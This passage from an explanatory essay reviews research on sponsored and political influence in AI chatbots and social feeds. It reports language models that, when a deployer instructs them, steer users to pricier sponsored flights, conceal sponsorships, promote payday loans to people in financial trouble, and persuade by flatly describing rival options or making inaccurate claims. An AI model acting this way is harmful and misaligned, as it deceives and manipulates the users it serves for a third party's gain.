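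These results fit the scoring formula, in which payments most easily change the order of products that are nearly equally good. They are weaker evidence about purchases where a poor match is expensive, such as loans or insurance.

### Chatbots with a sponsor in their instructions

Instead of choosing a number for w, a chatbot's deployer can add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's message, and leave the model to determine how far to favour the sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models handled such instructions. They described seven kinds of conflict between a user and a sponsor, including recommending a worse deal, interrupting a purchase, hiding a flaw and promoting something harmful.

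In the main test, the model worked for a flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The prompt encouraged it to favour those airlines but didn't require it to. A simulated user asked for a flight, and the model could choose between a sponsored one and another that cost roughly half as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results.

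Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Models could infer a user's wealth from details such as an occupation, and on average they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of well-off users and 48.6% of poorer ones. Letting a model reason before it answered tended to widen that gap.

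To separate the possible causes, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the site's commission and fitted this model to the recommendations:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c − s)/W + γ × r × s)

Here s is the price of the sponsored flight, c the price of the cheaper one, W the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. α captures the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of prices, wealth or commission, β how much it responds to the cost to the user, and γ how much it responds to the site's income. An extra $700 is 3.5% of the wealth of someone with $20,000 but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000, so a model with a high β is more likely to recommend the sponsored flight to the wealthier person.

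Most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission, unlike the laptop shop, which would change its recommendation as soon as another commission became more profitable. The instruction to favour a sponsor affected the models more than the amount of money at stake did. Some models recommended the more expensive flight even when the user had only enough money for the cheaper one, which happened in about 21% of such trials.

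Wu and colleagues then asked the models for a particular flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one, but nearly every time it concealed the sponsorship, which users would need to know about to judge how far to trust the model.

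The most worrying result came from a test in which a user in financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1% of trials, while the other nine models did so in at least 60%. Claude's refusals show that a model can weigh the harm to the user before following such an instruction.

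Deployers can change this behaviour, though not reliably. Most models favoured the user more when the prompt told them to act only in the user's interest. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly did the opposite, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time under that instruction. The tests used invented users and treated price as almost the only thing that mattered, whereas a real traveller might pay more for a better departure time. The tests also covered only sponsorship written into a prompt. A company could instead train a model to favour sponsors, and reading the model's instructions would not reveal that bias.

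### A short prompt that removed the effect

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models and two that Wu and colleagues had also tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models 53.0%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to well-off users than to poorer ones.

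The replication confirmed that a user's wealth affects recommendations more than the commission does, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo. At a commission of 10%, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 10% of users with $500 and 88% of those with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rates by only a few percentage points.

Maier and colleagues estimated α for GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.81 and presented this as a match for the original 0.86. Their figure is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69%. The original values for α all lie between 0 and 1, and Wu and colleagues describe them as base recommendation rates, which suggests that they are probabilities. If so, the two numbers are on different scales and the match is weaker than it looks.

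The replication's main addition was a test of what users themselves could do. The researchers added one of four requests, each at most thirty tokens (roughly twenty words), to the user's message.

| Request added by the user | Sponsored picks, ten open models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
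| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request nearly eliminated sponsored picks. Despite the paper's title, it asked for more than a table. It also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and a model that follows this instruction can't favour an expensive sponsor. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well on the open models. The experiment didn't test a table alone, so it can't show how much the table contributed.

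The remedy also works better for flights than for many other purchases. Someone choosing a therapist or a pension may not be able to reduce what she wants to a simple rule, which is often why she asked for advice. And the prompt helps only people who suspect a problem and know what to write.

Maier and colleagues didn't try the requests on the payday-loan question. Without them, the ten open models promoted such loans in 95.8% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These figures may be too high because the researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so even a warning would have counted as promotion. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, but that sample is too small to support the estimate. Even if it contained no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, which would still leave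 most of the promotion in place. A person desperate for cash is also poorly placed to ask for a comparison table, so the researchers conclude that protection has to come from the model's own safety training.

The flight results also depend on how the replies were judged. Three language models judged the same text, and their ratings put the open models' sponsored rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. The table request brought the rate close to zero under all three judges, so the size of the original problem is less certain than the effect of the request.

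### Whether people follow the advice, and whether they notice

Tests on simulated users can't show whether real people accept what a sponsored chatbot recommends. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The researchers secretly picked one in five of the displayed books at random to be sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

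Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. In the table, detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
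| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled, and the five models didn't differ significantly. Placing sponsored books first had a surprisingly small effect, given how much attention the top of a list usually gets. Perhaps people choosing one book read further down the list than people scrolling through a feed.

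Salvi and colleagues also analysed how the chatbots persuaded people. People more often chose a sponsored book when the model added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. These tactics predicted sponsored choices better than the models' warm praise for the sponsored books did. The models rarely made outright false claims. Describing the other books flatly is a form of selective truth, like leaving out laptop C's battery life. The models chose these tactics in response to each conversation, so the analysis can't show that the tactics caused the choices.

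The labels appeared to have little effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, and the margins of error allow for anything from no effect to a fall of about 12 percentage points. The comparison is also weaker because the two groups took part in separate studies a few weeks apart. The experiment does show that a persuasive chatbot remains highly effective with a label, since more than half of the warned participants chose a sponsored book.

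After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1, which gives some indication of whether the persuasion left them with worse books. Between 30% and 39% kept their book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. It may also reflect the design, because the sponsored books were picked at random from results that already matched the participant's request, so they would often have been nearly as good as the others. When participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. That is roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep their book, which suggests that at least a small group would have chosen differently with full information.

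The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that a deployer can sell the products it is paid to promote, but much weaker evidence of how much buyers lose. A real sponsor would pay most to promote products that wouldn't sell on merit, so buyers could lose more than they did in the experiment. But participants had only one session and little at stake, and people who used the same chatbot for months might learn to discount its advice.

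In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised adverts into its replies. They too found that users can fail to recognise adverts, even when the system discloses them. The quality of the replies offers few clues, since adding adverts lowered the model's scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks, according to the 2024 version of the paper.

### Keeping adverts apart from answers

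AI companies say that they don't let sponsors influence answers in this way. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT early in 2026. It says the adverts don't affect the content of ChatGPT's answers, and Microsoft has said that sponsored content should stay distinct from the assistant's own responses (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026, *Monetizing Intelligence*). OpenAI does use the conversation to choose adverts. Google uses both the question and the generated answer to choose adverts for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and Meta uses conversations with its AI features to personalise adverts across its apps.

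The experiments with sponsored prompts show what a booking site or a shop could do with the same models, but they don't describe ChatGPT if OpenAI keeps its promise. They also show how much that promise matters to users, since OpenAI has a strong commercial incentive to break it and few users would notice.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, designed an auction that would enforce this separation. The chatbot first writes its answer without any adverts. The system then identifies gaps between passages and estimates what each gap is about. Advertisers bid in advance on broad topics, such as hotels or airlines, and never see the user's question. For each gap, an advertiser's score is

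Advertiser's score = Σ bid for topic × probability that the gap concerns that topic

Suppose a chatbot writes an itinerary for New York, and an airline and a hotel chain bid to place adverts in the gaps between paragraphs. Each advertiser's score is its bid multiplied by the probability that the gap concerns its topic. The airline bids 5 and the hotel chain bids 9. After the paragraph on transport, the probabilities are 70% for airlines and 20% for hotels, so the airline wins by 3.5 to 1.8. After the paragraph on places to stay, they are 10% and 80%, so the hotel chain wins by 7.2 to 0.5. The winner's advert appears with a label, in a fixed form that the company has already checked, and the surrounding text doesn't change.

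This removes the tactics that worked best on the book buyers, because the advertiser has no say in how the chatbot describes rival products. Some of the conflict remains, because the auction aims to maximise "social welfare", which Xu and colleagues define as the benefit to advertisers and the platform. Users' interests count only indirectly, through the requirement that adverts fit the text. The company whose chatbot writes the answers also still earns more when they contain a paragraph about hotels, so over time it could train the chatbot to raise profitable subjects without letting advertisers edit the answers.

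Users also dislike the adverts that are most valuable to sponsors. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 18,000 human judgements on pairs of answers that differed only in the position of an advert. The easier an advert was to notice, the less people tended to like the answer. When adverts were labelled as sponsored, people preferred them closer to the end of the answer. A deployer that wants clicks therefore has a reason to put adverts where its users least want them, or to leave them unlabelled where rules permit.

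In an April 2025 survey of 48 people by Xu and colleagues, 64.6% called adverts in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. The sample is small, and the survey didn't ask people to choose between seeing adverts and paying for the chatbot.

### What the adverts pay for

The main argument for advertising is that it can fund a chatbot for people who don't pay. Every answer costs money to produce, and many people won't buy a subscription. ChatGPT's adverts had reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion by the end of August 2026. At launch, users could avoid them by buying a more expensive plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. Even if an advert slightly worsens a free service, its user may still be far better off than with no service.

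Ji and colleagues built an economic model of this trade-off. A single company offers plans that differ in quality, advertising and price. Users differ in how much they value quality, from 0 to 1, and each picks the plan that suits her best. If a plan has quality q and an advertising level a between 0 and 1, then

Quality the user experiences = q × (1 − δa)

Advertising revenue = λqa + r(a − a²/2)

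The number δ is the share of quality that full advertising destroys, for instance by making advice less reliable. The number λ measures how much the company's advertising income rises with quality, and r is the advertising income it earns regardless of quality. Providing quality q costs the company q²/2.

Without adverts, the company gives no useful service to the half of users who value quality least. It could sell them a cheap, basic plan at a profit, but some of its better-paying customers would switch to it. The extra money from adverts can make the basic plan worth offering.

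The next table shows the result for one set of values that Ji and colleagues use, in which full advertising reduces quality by 60% (δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2, r = 0.15).

| Users, by how much they value quality | What they get when the company can use adverts | Compared with subscriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | No useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | Useful service with full advertising | Better off |
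| Next 18% | Better service with some advertising | Worse off |
| Top 15% | The best service, with no adverts | Worse off |

The last group sees no adverts but still loses. Its service stays the same, but advertising makes the plans just below it worse, so switching to one of them is less attractive and the company can charge more. By the model's formulas, a user at 0.9 on the scale pays about 7% more for an identical service.

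A legal limit on advertising can help or hurt users. In another example, full advertising destroys 90% of quality and better service earns much more from advertisers (δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5, r = 0.18). The total benefit to users is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 if the law bans adverts, and 0.049 if it caps advertising at 78% of its maximum. The cap stops the company from ruining its cheaper plans while leaving it enough advertising income to keep improving them.

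In the first example, however, slightly tightening the limit on advertising from its maximum would make users as a group worse off. Ji and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some users get no useful service. Losing advertising income leads the company to cut off a few more people at the bottom, and their loss outweighs the gain to others. A regulator would need to know which case applies, but δ and λ are hard to observe.

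The case for advertising depends heavily on λ. If better service didn't make adverts more valuable, the company would have no reason to improve the plans of people who pay little, and advertising wouldn't bring useful service to anyone who lacked it before. Ji and colleagues cite company statements about using conversations to match adverts, but acknowledge that these don't establish the effect. Their model also includes only one company, and competition might limit what it could charge.

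For sponsored advice, the model's most important assumption is that users know how much the adverts reduce the quality of what they get. In the model, a company that lets sponsors distort its answers loses subscription income because users will pay less. Most of the book buyers who talked to a persuasive chatbot noticed nothing, so the risk of losing income may be a weak restraint in practice.

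## Recommenders that carry a political message

Someone who buys laptop C discovers within a week that its battery lasts four hours, but a user whose feed has persuaded her to support a bad housing policy may never discover her mistake. The policy might not pass, and if it does, its effects will take years to appear and will be hard to separate from those of changes in wages or interest rates. Her vote almost certainly didn't change the outcome, so she has little reason to work out whether the policy her feed promoted affected her rent.

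The user's option to leave therefore restrains the deployer less than the shopper's restrained the laptop shop, because the user has no reason to leave over a loss she hasn't noticed. Leaving also protects her less than it protects the shopper, who can escape the bad laptops by changing shops. If the user deletes the app, she still lives under the government that other users elected.

A deployer can also gain a lot from changes too small for users to notice. If a feed reaches 10 million voters and changes one vote in a hundred, it changes 100,000 votes, enough to decide many elections. But 99 users in 100 vote as they would have anyway, and the other thinks she simply changed her mind.

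A user may be right to change her view if the feed showed her good evidence. But a political deployer gains when her view moves in its direction, whether or not the evidence supports the change.

### Where a political lean comes from

A feed can favour one political side because its owner wants that side to win, because a campaign has paid for exposure, or because that side's posts happen to draw more engagement. An outside observer may not be able to tell which of these is the cause.

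Take X's 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, and two invented posts. A post about immigration has a 2% chance of a reply and a 5% chance of a like, so it scores 0.295. A post about hospitals has a 1% chance of a reply and a 12% chance of a like, so it scores 0.195. If conservatives post more about immigration and liberals more about hospitals, the feed will lean to the right although nobody chose that. Now suppose instead that both posts would have scored 0.195, and the owner secretly adds 0.1 to the one he agrees with. The final scores are identical, and an outsider who sees only the order of the posts can't tell which of the two happened. (An owner could also notice an accidental lean, like it and leave it alone, which is somewhere between the two.)

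Paid influence is easier to study because adverts are labelled. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, removing political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for six weeks before the 2020 American presidential election. They found no detectable effect on turnout, feelings about the candidates, polarisation or even campaign donations, although fundraising adverts were the most common kind.

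Most presidential adverts went to the party's own supporters, and the researchers also found no effect from removing adverts among Democrats or Republicans separately. This suggests that the overall lack of effect wasn't due to the two parties' adverts cancelling out. The result may not apply to other campaigns, however, because almost everyone already had a firm opinion of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Adverts about an obscure ballot measure might do more.

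### Endorsing every good policy and some bad ones

A sender can persuade people without telling them anything false, even when they know its aim. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses which investigations to run and must report the results honestly to a judge. Their numerical example applies equally well to a feed that endorses policies.

Suppose 30 out of 100 proposed policies are good and 70 are bad. A reader knows these proportions but can't tell which policies are which. She supports a policy if she thinks it has at least a 0.5 chance of being good, and she values a correct judgement at 1 and a mistaken one at 0. Without further information, she opposes every policy and is right about 70 of them.

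The feed wants her support for every policy, good or bad. It adopts a rule, which she knows, of endorsing all the good policies and 3/7 of the bad ones. That makes 30 good policies and 30 bad ones. When she sees an endorsement, her belief that the policy is good becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

which is just enough for her to support it. The feed wins her support 60% of the time, although she knows that only 30% of policies are good.

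| What the feed does | Policies she supports | Policies she judges correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70 |
| Endorses only good policies | 30 | 100 |
| Endorses good policies and 3/7 of bad ones | 60 | 70 |
| Endorses everything, while she thinks it endorses only good policies | 100 | 30 |

In the third row she gains nothing from reading the feed, because she wrongly supports 30 bad policies instead of wrongly opposing 30 good ones. If the feed endorsed half of the bad policies instead of 3/7, her belief that an endorsed policy is good would drop to 0.46 and she would ignore endorsements. If it endorsed less than 3/7 of them, it would win less support than it could.

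The feed can win a more cautious reader's support for fewer policies, but she is no better off, because it still endorses just enough bad policies to leave her indifferent. If she starts out unpersuaded, the largest share of policies it can get her to support is her starting belief divided by the belief she requires. For example, if she starts out 30% sure that a policy is good and needs to be 75% sure, that share is 40%.

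Personalisation gives a feed an advantage over a newspaper, which must use one rule for all its readers. Suppose half of the readers support a policy once their belief reaches 0.4, and the other half require 0.6. The newspaper does best by satisfying the stricter half, which wins everyone's support 50% of the time. A feed can use a looser rule for the first group and win their support 75% of the time, while still winning the second group's 50% of the time, for an average of 62.5%.

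### Which assumptions real feeds break

The reader in this model is unusually well protected because she knows the feed's rule, which real users don't. The last row of the table shows what can happen if she instead takes endorsements to be honest. The feed can then endorse everything, and she ends up right about only 30 policies, far fewer than she would have without the feed.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender can't distort or hide a result once it knows it, but a platform can bury an inconvenient story after reading it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a sender whose promise is only partly credible, such as a central bank that sometimes follows its official reporting rule and sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader prefers. In the policy example, the owner sometimes overrides the rule and endorses a policy regardless of its merits. If he does so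 less than 3/7 of the time, the feed can endorse fewer bad policies the rest of the time and still win 60% support. If he does so more often, a reader who knows this will ignore every endorsement. An owner with a political aim therefore has good reason to intervene rarely, or to keep people from learning how often he does.

In the basic model, sender and receiver also start with the same belief, which is seldom true in politics. Alonso and Câmara drop this assumption in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. In one of their examples, a politician designs a policy trial, hoping to get more effort from a bureaucrat. If they share a starting belief, no trial helps the politician on average, but if their beliefs differ, she may expect to gain from one.

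In this model, selective disclosure changes the reader's decisions but can't shift her average belief, a result that also matters for chatbots. Her belief starts at 0.3. It rises to 0.5 after an endorsement, which happens 60% of the time, and falls to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.3. If a known persuader moves people's beliefs in its favour on average, they aren't discounting its messages as fully as this reader does.

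### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that a real feed can shift political opinions comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues' *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed, For You, or the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. They assigned the feeds at random, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

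Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers compared those who switched to the other feed with those who stayed. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on (95% interval) | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
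| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist | +2.3 (−0.1 to 4.8) | −0.7 |

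Turning the algorithm on moved people to the right on all three political questions. Turning it off had no comparable effect, and none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. About three times as many people took part in that comparison, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result.

Some of the intervals in the middle column nearly reach zero, and testing many outcomes produces a few effects by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on raised the index by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions followed a bell curve, that would move someone at the median to about the 55th percentile. The shift is modest, but the experiment lasted only seven weeks and the participants were adults who already used X.

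The algorithm didn't change which party people identified with or how much warmer they felt towards their own party than the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are more rigid and slower to change than views about the news. The changes in opinion seem to have occurred among Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

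### The accounts people kept following

The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The algorithm therefore raised the share of conservative posts more than that of liberal posts, but participants still saw almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones in the algorithmic feed. This is unsurprising, since the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

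The mix of authors in the feed changed more than its political balance did. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

People who switched to the algorithm also began following more conservative activists, which could explain why turning it off did nothing. Someone who finds an activist through For You and follows him will keep seeing his posts in the chronological feed. The researchers checked what people's chronological feeds would have contained. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had never switched.

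This mechanism is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the two groups may also have differed in personality, such as in how much they wanted to control what they saw. Opinions may also last once formed, whichever accounts a person follows.

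The experiment does not show that Elon Musk, who had owned the platform since the previous autumn, or anyone else at X intended to move users to the right. It compares the algorithm with a chronological feed, and the lean could have come from either the owner's wishes or the ordinary pursuit of engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so engagement played a large part in selecting them. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the owner's preferences, but their experiment did not vary those preferences. They also collected their data about a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

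### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In an earlier and larger project, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes didn't change significantly.

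Switching to a chronological feed on Facebook increased political content by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, but reduced uncivil posts by 43%, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). In another experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook cut political news by more than half. People learned less about the news, but their political attitudes stayed much the same. Reducing material from politically like-minded sources had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

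These results conflict less with the X experiment than they seem to. The Meta researchers took the algorithm away from people who were already using it, and doing that had no effect in the X experiment either. They did not measure the effect of first exposure to the algorithm, which would have been difficult by 2020. Experiments that remove people from a platform altogether fit this explanation, because they also cut people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation.

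The platforms also differ in how much political content they showed: political posts made up about half of the algorithmic feed on X, but only 13.5% of what participants saw on Facebook. The project's leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, offered other possible reasons for the null result: three months may be too short, the platforms had been around for many years, and people get political information elsewhere.

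Meta helped design the studies and processed the data, which is a reason for some caution. But it had agreed to reject designs only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they published. The larger problem is that a null result from removing an algorithm provides little evidence about how the algorithm affected people in earlier years.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

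*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tests a single change, whereas turning a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. The study, published in *Science* in 2025, is the re-ranking experiment on X that The Decoder reported on. The researchers used a language model to check political posts for eight warning signs, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

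In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users completed the ten-day trial. After three days without changes, the browser extension moved hostile posts far down some users' feeds and added more hostile posts to other users' feeds, while the control groups' feeds kept their normal order. Users then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more hostile posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals include effects close to zero. The researchers equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. This comparison may make a week's effect sound more lasting than it is, because they measured it only a day after the experiment ended.

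The experiment shows that whoever controls the order of a feed can affect users' political feelings without writing or deleting any posts. Most users wouldn't know, since 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. The experiment doesn't show that X uses this power, because the researchers chose the intervention themselves.

The engagement results weaken the earlier point that a company judging feeds by time spent would keep the more hostile one. In the 2024 version of the paper, the differences in time spent, likes and reposts were not statistically significant. A calmer feed may therefore lose the deployer little engagement, and a deployer that rejected it would need some other reason.

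### Evidence of deliberate tilting

Evidence that X's owner, Elon Musk, has tilted the feed on purpose is suggestive at best. In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*, Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared public engagement figures for Musk's account with those for other prominent accounts. They found that views, likes and reposts of Musk's posts rose sharply around 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Trump, and by more than those of the other accounts.

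That was also the day a gunman tried to kill Trump, and an endorsement from the world's richest man would have attracted attention under any algorithm. A second result is harder to explain by public interest. Republican-leaning accounts gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones, but not more likes or reposts. If readers' enthusiasm had caused the extra views, likes and reposts should have risen too. Still, the researchers had only public counts for a limited set of accounts, so they couldn't see whether X had changed its code.

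Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Huszár and colleagues, *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the platform. The researchers compared ordinary users with a randomly chosen group who had kept the chronological feed, and the mainstream right received more amplification than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. Some of the researchers worked for Twitter, which had no obvious reason to want this result. The study is good evidence that a feed can lean right without an owner who wants it to, but it can't rule out that Musk later added to the lean.

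TikTok raises a similar question about a government's influence. ByteDance, a Chinese company, owned the app when researchers collected the data discussed here. In 2023, the Network Contagion Research Institute and Rutgers University compared the number of posts under various hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. The ratio of TikTok posts to Instagram posts was much lower for topics the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet and the Uyghurs, than for other topics.

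Hashtag counts are a poor measure of suppression. Instagram is older than TikTok, so it has had more time to accumulate posts about events such as the Hong Kong protests, and the two apps have different users in different countries. India, for example, where many people are interested in Tibet, banned TikTok in 2020. The counts also measure what people posted, which may have little to do with what the algorithm promoted.

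Finkelstein and colleagues (2025), including several of the same researchers, used a better test in *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China*. They searched for sensitive terms from new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. TikTok returned a smaller share of videos critical of the Chinese government than the other two did. Ranking by engagement should have produced the opposite pattern, because critical videos on TikTok drew more likes and comments than favourable ones.

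This makes an innocent explanation harder to defend, but it doesn't show who was responsible. Accounts friendly to Beijing could have posted enough travel videos and songs under the search terms to crowd out criticism without TikTok's help. The study also looked at search results rather than the main feed, which is what most people on TikTok watch. Its survey found that heavier users had a more favourable view of China's human rights record, but people who already held that view may have been more comfortable using the app.

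Comparing exposure with engagement is still the most promising approach for outsiders. If a feed repeatedly shows one side more than that side's engagement would predict, pursuing clicks can't be the whole explanation. But outsiders would need the code, internal messages or a witness to show intent.

### Chatbots that argue a case

A feed can only use posts that people have written, whereas a chatbot can produce an argument for any position its deployer chooses. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the final ratings with a control group's.

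Conversation was considerably more persuasive than a written message. For example, talking with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of facts. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Information about the individual user added less than one point. This suggests that the amount of evidence matters more in a conversation than matching the argument to someone's profile, the method behind the personality-based adverts.

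A deployer doesn't need the largest model to persuade users, either. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the user most. With its help, the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The more persuasive settings were often less accurate. In one comparison, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when the researchers told it to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since one model that was told to make facts up made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many supporting claims runs out of accurate ones.

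In the policy example, a reader who knows that the feed wants her support doesn't change her beliefs on average, but people in this experiment tended to move towards whichever position the model defended, left-wing or right-wing. If they had fully allowed for one-sided argument, they would have found some cases stronger than expected and others weaker, and the shifts would have roughly cancelled out. Agreement isn't the same as a probability, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a political deployer can do better with real people than with the ideal reader in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

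Human persuaders do this too, so a follow-up compared them with AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They also moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

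The advantage came largely from speed and volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to similar lengths and delays, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

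In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. So the AI can influence what people do as well as what they say in a survey, at least when the cause is popular and the sum is small.

Most of the change in attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. To benefit from the larger initial effect, a campaign would have to reach voters shortly before they voted or keep talking to them.

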